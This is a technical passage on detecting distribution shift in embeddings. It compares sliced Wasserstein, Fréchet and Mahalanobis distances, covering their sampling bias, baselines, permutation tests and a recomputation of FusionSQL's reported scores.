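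Extending the two-lump example to $D$ dimensions shows how fast the signal disappears as $D$ grows. Let the source be a standard Gaussian, and let each coordinate of the target be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The two distributions have the same mean and covariance. A slice along a coordinate axis still gives 0.40. In two dimensions, a slice at 45° gives only 0.20, because the target's projection has a third lump in the middle. In 100 dimensions, a typical random slice gives about 0.00004, so the sliced term multiplied by $D$ is about 0.004, while the true squared Wasserstein distance is about 40. Unlike the Fréchet term, the sliced term isn't exactly zero, but sampling noise would normally hide it.

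Nadjahi and colleagues turned this weakness into a fast approximation. If every projection is nearly Gaussian, the sliced term needs no slices at all:

$$\mathrm{SW}(S,T)\approx\frac1D\left[\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\left(\sqrt{V_S}-\sqrt{V_T}\right)^2\right],$$

where $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the total variances. They tested it on 10,000 artificial points per sample with independent, skewed coordinates. In 1,000 dimensions it took 0.02 seconds, compared with more than 8 seconds for 5,000 random slices, and it was more accurate.

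The approximation speeds up the computation, but wherever it is accurate, the sliced term depends only on the distance between the means and the difference in total spread. The term is then less informative as a shift descriptor than the full Fréchet term, which also reflects changes in how the variance is distributed among directions.

How far this applies to real embeddings depends on their geometry. The error bound that Nadjahi and colleagues use is small when the points are nearly equally far from their mean and two random points, seen from the mean, are nearly at right angles. They warn that real data may not meet these conditions. Embeddings often violate them. Müller and Hein found that vector lengths vary a lot, and Ying and colleagues found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. When lengths vary, each projection looks like a mixture of bell curves of different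 widths, so the term can still respond to a change in lengths. When the effective dimension is low, each projection sums fewer independent parts and keeps more of their shape.

In the extreme example from earlier, where one coordinate has standard deviation 1,000 and the other 8,191 have standard deviation 1, the large coordinate dominates nearly every slice, so the term measures little besides that coordinate's shape. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this, but it also spreads the variance over more directions and pushes the projections closer to a bell curve. Rescaling doesn't have this drawback for the other terms.

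If the sliced term computed on the centred samples matches $(\sqrt{V_S}-\sqrt{V_T})^2/D$ to within sampling noise, the random slices add no information beyond $V_S$ and $V_T$ for that pair of datasets.

### Shifts confined to a few directions

Averaging over all directions also dilutes a change that affects only a few of them. In 8,192 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random slice and any given direction is typically about 0.01, so a shift along that direction hardly moves the projections. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed this effect by using the sliced distance as a training signal to move one Gaussian onto another that differed only in its mean. Training was very slow with random slices, and slower in higher dimensions, but fast with a single slice along the line between the means.

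Bischoff and colleagues measured the same effect by testing whether the sliced distance could detect a shift between two samples. They drew 10,000 points per sample from a standard Gaussian in 5 to 1,000 dimensions and moved the mean of one coordinate by one standard deviation in one sample. With a fixed number of slices, the sliced distance failed to detect this shift as the number of dimensions grew. It detected changes much better when they affected every coordinate. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected the single-coordinate shift for every number of dimensions they tried.

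The sliced term fails because a real shift can add less to it than sampling noise does. A shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate adds $1/D$, which is 0.00012 at 8,192 dimensions. Even without a shift, two samples of 10,000 points have slightly different means, which adds about 0.0002 to a typical slice.

Using more slices reduces only the error from sampling $L$ random directions instead of averaging over all of them. For a mean shift, the relative standard error of the estimated squared distance is about $\sqrt{2/L}$, or 18% with 64 slices and 4% with 1,024. Even with infinitely many slices, the shift would still add exactly $1/D$ of its squared length to the squared distance. For a change in overall spread, nearly every slice gives the same value, so a few dozen are enough.

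The number of slices required depends more on the data's effective complexity than on $D$. *APEX* (2026) proposes a sliced metric for image embeddings and proves that the required number grows linearly with the dimension of the surface on which the embeddings lie, regardless of the number of coordinates. The proof concerns how well random slices approximate the average over all directions, so it does not rule out dilution.

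The average also doesn't show the direction of the shift. Keeping the value from each slice helps little, because even the best-aligned of 1,000 random slices in 8,192 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with that direction. The individual values have other uses. *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (2026), for example, fits a Gamma distribution to them as part of a method for detecting changes in data streams.

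### Searching for the best slice

The max-sliced Wasserstein distance replaces the average by the largest value over all directions:

$$\mathrm{MaxSW}(S,T)=\max_{\theta}\,W_2^2\left(\theta^\top S,\ \theta^\top T\right).$$

When the term takes the largest distance over directions, a mean shift of length 1 gives a value of 1 in any number of dimensions. The samples differ most along the direction with that largest distance, and a team can inspect it in the same way as the leading direction of the Fréchet term.

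Finding that direction is hard because the sorted order changes as the slice turns. Deshpande and colleagues note that there is no easy general method, so they approximate the direction by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart and using the direction along which it separates them. *Amortized Projection Optimization for Sliced Wasserstein Generative Models* (2022) trains a model to predict a good direction, which avoids a new search for each pair of samples. Any approximate search can miss the true maximum, so it tends to underestimate it.

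Searching over directions also inflates the value, because some direction will always show a large difference by chance. Two samples of 10,000 points from the same standard Gaussian in 8,192 dimensions have means about 1.3 apart. Projecting onto the line through the two means gives a squared distance of at least 1.6, even though there is no shift. That is more than a real shift of length 1 contributes.

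Choosing the slice on one half of the data and measuring the distance on the other half removes most of this inflation. Suppose that, in the same setting, the target has moved by 1. The line between the two half-sample means is a poor estimate of the true direction, with a cosine of about 0.48. Even so, the squared gap between the other halves along that line is about 0.23, compared with about 0.0004 from chance alone, so the shift that random slices missed is easy to detect. However, each step uses only half the data, which may be too little when the target sample is small.

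Martinez-Sermeno, Jaramillo and Van Horebeek (2026) argue in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distances for Bridging Empirical and True Distributions* that the single best slice works well when one difference dominates but can miss differences spread over several features. They study a version that combines distances along $D$ mutually perpendicular directions. One practical approximation greedily finds the best slice, then the best slice perpendicular to it, and so on. At 8,192 dimensions, a team would stop after a few directions.

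A milder remedy is to spread the random slices more evenly. *Repulsive Monte Carlo on the sphere for the sliced Wasserstein distance* (2025) tested this in up to 20 dimensions, and random orthogonal directions seemed to work best in the higher dimensions. But the benefit for a mean shift is proportional to $L/D$. With 64 slices in 8,192 dimensions, random directions are already nearly orthogonal, and making them exactly orthogonal reduces the variance of the estimate by less than 1%.

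### FusionSQL's hybrid slices

Pham and colleagues run PCA on a subsample of the combined source and target embeddings, then use the leading 8 to 10 principal directions and 16 to 24 random directions as slices. The table compares several mixtures against 64 random slices. Estimation error is the error of FusionSQL's final accuracy estimates, and the changes in it have margins of about ±0.1 percentage points.

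| Slices | Latency (seconds) | Memory (GB) | Change in estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 random | 3.42 | 8.9 | – |
| 4 principal, 12 random | 0.96 | 2.8 | +0.60% |
| 8 principal, 16 random | 1.27 | 3.2 | +0.19% |
| 10 principal, 24 random | 1.48 | 3.6 | −0.02% |
| 12 principal, 32 random | 1.94 | 4.5 | −0.05% |

With 8 principal and 16 random directions, the calculation takes 37% as long as with 64 random slices. The saving comes from using 37.5% as many slices, so it would be about the same if all 24 were random. The principal directions are therefore useful only if they help keep the error low. Pham and colleagues also found that the error levels off beyond about 32 slices, so 64 were more than the system needed. Comparing the hybrid with 24 or 32 random slices would be a stricter test.

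The small change in error doesn't show that the hybrid closely reproduces the ordinary sliced term, because the accuracy estimate also uses the Fréchet and Mahalanobis terms, which may make up for a poorer sliced term. The hybrid also estimates a different quantity. If the mean moves by 1 along one of the 8 principal directions in 8,192 dimensions, the slice in that direction contributes 1 and the others almost nothing. The average over 24 slices is then 0.042, about 340 times the value for uniformly random slices. Values from the two methods therefore aren't comparable, and neither are values from hybrids with different mixtures of slices.

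This extra weight helps detect shifts along directions with large variance. Only the random slices can detect shifts along other directions. PCA also ignores the shape of the distribution. In the example with the cube's corners, every direction has the same variance, so PCA does not favor the coordinate axes, which are the slices that reveal the lumps. Adding a slice along the line between the two means, or along the direction of a trained classifier, would cover more cases with almost no extra projection or sorting. Comparing several targets requires the same slices for each, which again means fitting the PCA on the source alone.

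### The Monge Inception Distance

In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose replacing FID, the Fréchet distance for generated images, with the sliced distance. Their Monge Inception Distance is the sliced Wasserstein term on Inception-v3 features, multiplied by $3D$, or about 6,000. They chose the factor 3 to make the values about as large as those of FID.

MIND's main advantage over FID is that it needs fewer images. Berthet and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of real images with other real samples and with samples from a generator trained on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. They counted how often the distance between two real samples was at least as large as the distance between a real and a generated one. MIND separated the two cases reliably from 5,000 images per sample, while FID needed more than 10,000. With 5,000 images, MIND also tracked the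 generator's progress during training much as FID did with 50,000. FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, whereas each slice in MIND requires only sorting the projected values.

At 5,000 images, MIND used less than a hundredth of the time and a tenth of the memory that FID did, and between 100 and 1,000 slices were enough. These savings apply only to the distance calculation, which usually takes less time than producing the images and running the encoder.

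Bischoff and colleagues had found something similar with the same encoder. The sliced distance separated generated from real images even in small samples, but FID did so only in samples of more than about 2,000 images. The sliced distance was also larger between dog and non-dog photographs than between two sets of non-dog photographs, but FID was not.

It is less clear that MIND works well because it compares the shapes of the distributions. Berthet and colleagues also tested a sliced version of FID, which keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each projection. It put five stages of the generator's training in the right order about as well as MIND did. On that task, the benefit apparently came from slicing, which avoids the large covariance matrix, and comparing full distributions along each slice added little. One would expect this if most projections are close to Gaussian.

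In another experiment, Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of one image and altered them, with no visible change, until their features approached a set of points with the same mean and covariance as those of real images. This reduced sliced FID to 4.2% of its original value and FID to 11.2%, but MIND only to 31.1%. MIND's smaller drop shows that random slices of Inception features retain some information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and spread. Still, MIND fell by more than two thirds even though the set looked like one image repeated thousands of times.

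A sliced distance can also miss differences that the encoder doesn't capture. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to match real images in DINOv2 features. The sliced distance in those features, scaled so that real images score 1, fell from 1.81 to 1.01. By that measure the generated images were about as good as real ones, and some did look real, but a typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys. Feng and colleagues therefore average the scaled distance over 14 encoders. A natural shift in users' questions won't be optimized against one encoder in this way, but the encoder can still fail to capture it.

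### Slicing clouds of tokens

With text, mean pooling discards shape before any slicing begins. Two questions whose token vectors have the same average but a different spread get the same embedding. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, avoid this by treating each text as a cloud of token vectors and comparing two collections of clouds. SOL stands for sliced optimal transport for language, and it slices twice:

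1. Choose a random direction, project all of a text's token vectors onto it and sort the results. This gives the text's quantile function along that direction.
2. Choose a random weighting function and take the weighted average of the quantile function, which reduces the text to one number.
3. Do the same for every text in both collections, then sort the two lists of numbers and compute the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.
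4. Repeat with many directions and weighting functions, average, take the square root and multiply by $\sqrt D$.

If the weights in step 2 were all equal, the number would be the projection of the mean-pooled embedding. With unequal weights, for example positive at one end and negative at the other, the number also depends on the spread and shape of the token cloud. The factor $\sqrt D$ plays the same role here as the factor $D$ does for the squared term.

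Kornhardt and colleagues built SOL to judge text generators, so most of their tests compare generated with real text. In one test that resembles a train-test shift, they took a mixture of world news and sports articles as the reference, then removed the sports articles or added articles on two new topics. SOL rose in both cases. In another test, they gradually replaced a sample of web texts with copies of a single text. Generative perplexity, a standard score that measures how predictable a text is to a language model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply.

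They also compared SOL with people's rankings of eight combinations of model and sampling method by how human the text seemed. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, SOL's rank correlation with those rankings was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE, an established measure that groups texts into clusters. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight can account for that difference. The choice of encoder mattered more, since SOL reached 0.952 with Dream, a newer language model with 7 billion parameters.

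SOL needs more slices than FusionSQL uses. Its value was stable with 1,024 directions and 1,024 weighting functions for GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 dimensions, and Kornhardt and colleagues recommend 8,192 of each for Dream, which has 3,584 dimensions. With no shift, SOL was 2.1 between two sets of real web text, compared with 22.2 between real web text and the output of a standard language model. With 5,000 texts per side and 1,024 slices of each kind, the distance took about a second to compute. Producing the token vectors took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream, but a team that runs its model on the source and target questions already produces these vectors and can use them if it computes the projections before pooling.

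## Telling a real shift from sampling noise

None of the three distances is zero in practice, even when source and target come from the same distribution. Two random samples always differ a little, and these differences don't cancel because they are squared before being added. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is $D$ even for the source data itself, and it is higher for new data from the same distribution. In thousands of dimensions, these effects can be much larger than the shift a team is looking for.

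### The Fréchet term without a shift

Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the mean of $n$ independent points has a sampling variance of $\lambda/n$. Adding this up over all directions and both samples gives the expected mean part of the Fréchet term when there is no shift:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_S-\hat\mu_T\|^2=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With identity covariance, $D=4{,}096$ and $n=m=1{,}000$, this is $4{,}096\times0.002\approx8.2$. A real shift of one standard deviation along one axis would add only 1.

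The covariance part of the Fréchet distance, its trace term, is usually far noisier than the mean part. With identity covariance and $n=m$, each of the $D^2$ entries in an estimated covariance matrix has an error variance of about $1/n$, so the squared differences between the two matrices add up to about $2D^2/n$. Near the identity, the covariance part is about a quarter of that sum, or $D^2/(2n)$. For $D=4{,}096$ and 10,000 points per sample, it is about 839, compared with 0.8 for the mean part.

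This formula fails when $n$ is below $D$, because the estimated covariance matrix is then rank-deficient. In 4,096 dimensions, a sample of 1,000 points has zero measured variance along at least 3,097 directions, and these directions differ between the two samples. For Gaussian samples of this size, random-matrix theory gives a covariance term of about 4,840 in the Fréchet distance, which is more than the total variance of either distribution.

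Embeddings with a low effective dimension have less of this noise. If 100 directions shared the same total variance of 4,096 equally, the covariance part would be about 205 with 1,000 points per sample, and the mean part would still be 8.2. With identity covariance, the diagonal variant's expected value is about 12, because it estimates 4,096 variances instead of millions of covariances. This lower noise is a good reason to prefer it for small target samples, even though it ignores correlations. *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions* (2019) derives a corrected estimate of the full covariance part for samples about as large as the number of dimensions.

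A simpler correction relies on the bias being roughly proportional to $1/n$. A team computes the term at several sample sizes, fits a straight line to the results as a function of $1/n$, and reads off the value at $1/n=0$. Chong and Forsyth (2019) proposed extrapolating FID to an infinite sample in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, and *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses such a linear fit to evaluate simulated particle showers.

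In *MSW*, Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026) computed FID on random subsets drawn from a set of 30,000 generated images. FID was 300% of the full-set value with 2,000 images and 177% with 5,000. If FID is plotted against 1/N, where N is the number of images, a straight line through those two points predicts 109% at 30,000, so extrapolation would have removed most of the inflation.

However, extrapolation needs more points ($n$) than dimensions ($D$). *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) proves that, for some Gaussians with equal variance in every direction, a fixed extrapolation rule of order $k$ leaves a bias of at least a constant multiple of $D\,(D/n)^{k+1}$. A straight-line fit has $k=1$. Each further order multiplies this bound by $D/n$, which lowers it only if $n$ is larger than $D$.

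### Fresh points look further away

Inverting an estimated covariance matrix magnifies errors in the small variances, which makes new data look further away than the data used for the fit. For Gaussian data, a new point from the same distribution has an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of about

$$D\,\frac{n-1}{n-D-2}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $D=4{,}096$, the factor is 1.69, so the average squared distance for new data rises from 4,096 to about 6,940. The 10,000 points used for the fit still average just under 4,096, so new data will look about 69% farther away than those points even without any shift. With $D=8{,}192$, the factor is 5.5. For the diagonal version, it is about 1.0002 because each variance is estimated separately.

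The inflation can also make the baseline misleading. Suppose the team splits its 10,000 source points in half, fits the covariance matrix to one half and measures the other half against it. The inflation factor is 5.5 for a matrix fitted to 5,000 points, but only 1.69 for one fitted to all 10,000. If the target is measured against the full 10,000, it would look much closer to the source than the source's second half does. It is safest to fit the matrix once, on part of the source, and use that fit for both the held-out source points and the target.

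### Too few points and too few slices

The sliced Wasserstein term has error from using a finite number of points and from using a finite number of slices. With 1,000 points per sample, unit variance and roughly Gaussian projections, one slice gives about 0.006 on average when there is no shift. The difference between the sample means accounts for 0.002 of this, and random differences in spread and shape account for the rest. Only more data reduces this average, because adding slices brings the result closer to the average over all directions, which is also about 0.006.

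Using a finite number of random slices adds scatter but no bias, and the scatter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine the two errors in a guarantee for data of bounded extent. If $n$ is the smaller sample size, their test reliably detects a shift once

$$\mathrm{SW}(S,T)\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\sqrt{\min(L,n)}},$$

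where SW is the term for the underlying distributions and $C$ depends on the data's extent and the error rates allowed. With 10,000 points and 64 slices, the number of slices limits the guarantee, so they recommend increasing $L$ in proportion to $n$.

They also prove that no test can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in the worst case, which is what "minimax-optimal" means. But the guarantee is in terms of the sliced distance, and a mean shift of length 1 contributes only $1/D$ to that distance, so a test with the best possible rate can still miss the shift.

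### Building a no-shift baseline

1. Fix the layer, pooling, rescaling, PCA axes and slices.
2. Draw $m$ source examples at random as a stand-in for the target, and a fixed number of the remaining ones as the reference sample.
3. Compute the three terms between them.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and keep every value, since the spread matters as much as the average.
5. Compute the terms between the real target and a reference sample of the same size as in step 2.

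The sample sizes must match because the bias depends on them. Suppose two customers' questions both come from exactly the source distribution, with identity covariance and $D=4{,}096$. A team compares 500 questions from one customer and 5,000 from the other with 10,000 source questions. The expected squared distances between the sample means are 8.6 and 1.2, so the customer with fewer questions appears seven times as far away by this measure. The team can draw 500 questions from the larger set or compute a separate baseline for each customer at its own sample size.

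Matching sample sizes is not always enough. Chong and Forsyth point out that the bias in FID also depends on the generator being evaluated, so one generator can score better than another only because its bias is smaller. Shifted targets have the same problem, because a target with a wider spread has a noisier mean.

One way to report the result is to divide the target's distance by the average baseline. This ratio has no units, which is why Bhat and colleagues used one to compare encoders, but for the same shift it grows with the amount of data. For a real mean shift of length 1 in the same 4,096 dimensions, the ratio for the mean part is 1.12 with 1,000 points per sample and 13.2 with 100,000.

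Subtracting the baseline gives an excess, which is about 1 in both cases. It estimates the size of the shift, but in the units of the embeddings. Haouchat and colleagues use a version that needs no separate baseline. With equal sample sizes, it splits each sample into random halves and computes, for a distance $d$,

$$\tfrac12\left[d(S_1,T_2)+d(S_2,T_1)\right]-\tfrac12\left[d(S_1,S_2)+d(T_1,T_2)\right].$$

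Without a shift, all four distances have the same expected value, so the excess averages zero and is often slightly negative. Haouchat and colleagues reduced its scatter by using up to 16 blocks per sample instead of two. For sets of images from the same distribution, the corrected distance averaged within 0.1 standard deviations of zero at every size from 8 to 8,192 images, while uncorrected FID was 9 to 115 standard deviations above zero.

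### Baselines on real embeddings

Raw distances can rank datasets in the wrong order. In *VIBE*, a benchmark for vector search, Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between search queries and the collection being searched, and the distance between two samples of the collection itself. The table gives four of their eight datasets, with the ratio of the two distances added.

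| Collection and queries | $D$ | Fréchet, no shift | Fréchet, queries | Ratio | Sliced, no shift | Sliced, queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: passages, questions | 640 | 0.038 | 0.532 | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.0176 | 44 |
| LAION: images, text | 512 | 0.031 | 0.882 | 29 | 0.0004 | 0.0328 | 82 |
| CQADupStack with MUVERA: forum posts, queries | 5,120 | 6.13 | 47.3 | 8 | 0.0075 | 0.548 | 73 |
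| Llama-3-8B: attention keys, attention queries | 128 | 0.193 | 32.7 | 169 | 0.0107 | 2.79 | 261 |

Two samples of the same forum posts are 6.13 apart in Fréchet distance, more than ten times the distance between HotpotQA's passages and questions. Without this baseline, the posts would seem to have shifted more than HotpotQA. The posts have the lowest Fréchet ratio, but their sliced ratio is close to LAION's. Their representations have 5,120 dimensions, which probably inflates the Fréchet baseline. The smallest sliced baselines have only one significant digit, so HotpotQA's ratio of 44 could be anything from 39 to 50. These shifts are also very large, such as from images to text, so any reasonable test would detect them.

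Smaller ratios are harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that tests for whether an image was in a model's training data were instead detecting differences between the image collections. Their measure, WiRED, is the sliced Wasserstein distance between two collections divided by the distance between two separate parts of the first collection, with all samples the same size. They compute this ratio with features from an image classifier and again with fine-texture features, then keep the larger result.

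The WiRED ratio was between 2.1 and 6.6 for four pairs of collections that differed in date or origin, and between 0.94 and 1.25 for seven pairs from standard or random splits of one dataset. A classifier trained to separate the two halves did no better than chance on one pair with a ratio of 1.22 (AUROC 48.5%), but did slightly better than chance on the pair with a ratio of 0.94 (57.1%). A single ratio of 1.2 from 300 images per side is therefore weak evidence of a shift. Taking the larger of two ratios also raises the result a little. Repeating the split would show how much the ratio varies by chance.

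A fixed threshold uses no baseline. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested one at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. It raised an alarm when the unsquared sliced Wasserstein distance exceeded 0.05. In 60 comparisons of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with no shift, the false-alarm rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the sample size. On the retailer's data, which had far more rows and only 11 columns, the same threshold gave false alarms about 10% of the time. On the images, a kernel-based distance with a threshold set by random shuffling had a false-alarm rate consistent with the intended 5%.

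The retailer's data also shows why both samples must be drawn the same way. In some experiments, Pullu and colleagues compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each new batch. A test that examined each column separately flagged every batch, whether or not it contained a shift. Two columns of identifiers differed by about 0.20 on the test's scale from 0 to 1 in every batch, while the shift the researchers had added contributed only 0.06. Randomly sampling both tables or removing the identifiers might have prevented this, but they didn't test either remedy.

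### Permutation tests

A permutation test turns the baseline into a probability. If there is no shift, the labels "source" and "target" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference. The test pools the two samples, deals the points at random into groups of size $n$ and $m$, and recomputes the distance. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B},$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one. With 199 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.005. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the data, and it holds the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level even for small samples.

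Tran and Schreuder apply a permutation test to the sliced Wasserstein distance. They project and sort the pooled points once per slice and reuse the order for every shuffle, so 200 shuffles take much less computation than 200 full calculations. With only 50 points per sample in 60 dimensions, the test gave false alarms in 4.8% to 5.0% of 2,000 trials at a nominal 5% significance level.

Its power, the probability of detecting a real shift, was good but seldom the best. It detected changes in variance about as well as kernel tests did, and it detected the shift when nines made up 15% of a set of handwritten sixes. It did worse than the kernel tests when only the mean of a 60-dimensional Gaussian changed. Adding slices steadily improved its power in that case, as expected when most random slices miss the direction of the shift.

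A permutation test must treat source and target alike when shuffling. If the source sample is the model's training data, the test can find a significant difference even when the inputs come from the same distribution, so held-out source data is safer. For the Mahalanobis term, a team can set aside held-out points, fit the covariance matrix to the rest and shuffle the resulting distances without refitting. The test should count unusually small values as well as large ones.

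Testing three terms separately at the 5% level can raise the overall false-alarm rate to 15%. It is better to express each term as a number of standard deviations from its average over the shuffles and use the largest as the test statistic. Comparing it with the same maximum computed for every shuffle gives one valid p-value. Haouchat and colleagues combine up to six statistics in a similar way. They cut each set of images into 16 blocks and randomly swap matching blocks between the sets. Across 10,000 comparisons without a shift, their test gave 533 false alarms at the 5% level.

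MSW is a sliced distance on pixels that uses fixed filters at several scales instead of random directions in an embedding space. To compare it with other distances, Haouchat and colleagues added a controlled distortion to one of two sets of images. They counted the distortion as detected by one of the other distances if that distance exceeded its 95th percentile over 100 comparisons without the distortion. They then looked for the weakest distortion that each of these distances detected with 80% power.

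With 500 face images per set and pixel values from 0 to 1, MSW detected noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005, while FID detected it only at 0.01. FID was more sensitive to differences in content. It needed a median of 8 images per set to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object, such as boats and horses, while MSW needed 32.

Detection also depended on the testing procedure. An earlier sliced distance for images, which uses random convolutions, detected four of ten kinds of distortion with the 95th-percentile rule. Haouchat and colleagues' own test detected all ten using the same projections. Their test gives more weight to projections whose differences are consistent across blocks, while an ordinary sliced distance weights all projections equally. A team that detects no shift with the sliced term might therefore try reweighting its slices before collecting more data.

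### Examples that belong together

Shuffling single questions is valid only if the questions are independent. Questions from one user, or about one document, resemble each other. If each user contributes $k$ questions and the correlation between two questions from the same user is $\rho$, the sampling variance of the mean is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

With 1,000 questions from 50 users, $k=20$, and if $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 6.7. In the example with identity covariance, the expected mean part without a shift is then about 55. Shuffling individual questions splits each user's questions between the two samples, so the shuffled values stay near 8.2. The test will therefore almost always indicate a shift, even when the original samples differ only in which users they contain.

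The remedy is to split and shuffle whole groups, such as all the questions about one database. Haouchat and colleagues cut four crops from each photograph in one experiment and kept all four in the same block. If the target covers a single new database, the team can treat each source database in turn as a stand-in target and compare it with the other source databases. With 200 source databases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, however many questions the new database has. If the databases have very different numbers of questions, the team should cut them to the same size before comparing them.

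### When every difference is significant

With enough data, a good test will detect any difference, however small. In the example with identity covariance and 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 points per sample are enough to detect a mean shift of about 0.67 standard deviations along one axis with 80% power. The detectable shift falls to 0.067 with 100,000 points and 0.02 with a million. Real training and target data almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so a service that tests millions of logged questions will get a tiny p-value nearly every time. In 500 face images, MSW detected noise of about an eighth of one grey level, which no viewer would notice.

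The excess is more informative at this scale because it converges to the size of the shift as the samples grow. A team can compare it with the ordinary variation between past weeks, which random splits of one source sample don't include. Pullu and colleagues set the threshold for their kernel-based distance from 29 batches of the retailer's data that preceded the added shift, and the false-alarm rate was about 3%. One of those batches scored about 20 times the average. It contained product collections 19% larger than usual, so the alarm was correct even though nobody had added a shift.

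## Reading the three numbers together

Each distance responds to several kinds of change, so a single value rarely identifies which one occurred, but comparing all three narrows the possibilities. The table shows six changes, ignoring sampling noise. The first three start from a two-dimensional source with variances 4 and 1, the correlation case starts from a two-dimensional source with both variances equal to 1, and the last two start from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. Brackets give the source's own value. The last column multiplies the sliced Wasserstein term by $D$ to put the one- and two-dimensional cases on the same scale.

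| Change in the target | Fréchet | Average squared Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviation of Mahalanobis distances | Sliced × $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 1 along the wide axis | 1 | 2.25 (2) | 0.69 (0.66) | 1 |
| Mean moves by 1 along the narrow axis | 1 | 3 (2) | 0.78 (0.66) | 1 |
| Both standard deviations halve | 1.25 | 0.5 (2) | 0.33 (0.66) | 1.25 |
| Correlation rises from 0 to 0.8 | 0.42 | 2 (2) | 0.76 (0.66) | 0.19 |
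| One cluster splits into two, same mean and variance | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (0.60) | 0.40 |
| 2% of points sit 10 standard deviations away | 0.55 | 2.98 (1) | 1.42 (0.60) | 1.16 |

### What the patterns suggest

A large Fréchet term with a Mahalanobis average below the source's own value suggests that the target is narrower than the source. A target that was wider by half would give the same Fréchet term but raise the Mahalanobis average to 4.5. If the Fréchet term is near its baseline but the sliced Wasserstein term is raised, this suggests a change in the distribution's shape. If the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distances more than doubles, a likely cause is a small group of target points far from the source.

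Other patterns can come from more than one kind of shift. Stretching the wide axis by 50% and shrinking the narrow one by 13%, without moving the mean, gives a Fréchet term of about 1.0, a Mahalanobis average of 3.0 and a scaled sliced term of 0.9, almost the same values as moving the mean along the narrow axis. Changes can also cancel in the Mahalanobis average. If the mean moves by 1 along the narrow axis and both variances halve, that average is 2, the same as with no shift, while the Fréchet term is 1.43.

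In the correlation case, swapping the source and target leaves the Fréchet term at 0.42 but raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance from 2 to 5.6, because the target then has points spread along directions in which the correlated source barely varies. With FusionSQL's diagonal variants, the two values stay at 0 and 2 whichever sample is the source.

### FusionSQL's labels and its printed values

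Pham and colleagues call the three terms global drift, tail risk and structural reorganisation, but these labels fit these cases only loosely. Moving the whole cloud sideways raises the sliced term without reorganising anything inside the cloud. If the cloud moves along a narrow axis, the Mahalanobis term rises even though no point has become more extreme relative to the rest of the target.

The paper illustrates the labels with scores for four transfers between benchmarks and two small examples. One transfer is from SParC to CoSQL, both sets of multi-turn questions about databases. Pham and colleagues call this transfer in-domain and count CoSQL among the simpler targets. Yet its Mahalanobis score of 6.05 is the highest of the six, while its Fréchet score is 0.79 and its sliced Wasserstein score is 0.27. If the labels were taken literally, this in-domain transfer would have the greatest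 tail risk in the table.

The paper also reports means and variances of the embeddings after PCA to four dimensions, so readers can check the scores. The next table checks four of the six rows. The joins example compares a simple question about one table with a question that needs several tables. The missing-average example compares a request for average salaries with an SQL query that leaves out the averaging. The means and variances give the average squared Mahalanobis distance, and the average distance can't exceed the square root of that value.

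| Comparison | Fréchet, printed | Fréchet, recomputed | Mahalanobis, printed | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins example | 1.95 | 0.87 | 2.60 | 4.38 |
| Missing-average example | 2.10 | 0.14 | 3.85 | 2.04 |
| WikiSQL to Spider | 4.92 | 4.14 | 5.41 | 5.03 |
| SParC to CoSQL | 0.79 | 0.20 | 6.05 | 2.23 |

The recomputed Fréchet values use the textbook diagonal formula and are lower than the printed ones in every row. Three of the four Mahalanobis scores are larger than the printed statistics allow. FusionSQL defines this term as two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, but the table gives only one. Adding the two wouldn't explain the scores, since their sum can be at most 3.2 for SParC to CoSQL. The sliced score of 1.05 in the missing-average example is also too large, because the example's means and variances allow an average distance of at most 0.87 over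 uniformly random slices. Only the Euclidean distance column matches, with distances between the means agreeing to two decimals in all four rows.

As with the score for BIRD to WikiSQL, a different space or scaling may explain the discrepancy, and FusionSQL's variance-ratio terms may account for some of the Fréchet gap. But using all 8,192 dimensions wouldn't be enough to produce a Mahalanobis score of 6.05, because the average distance in that many dimensions is near 90 even without a shift. The score would also need rescaling that the paper doesn't describe.

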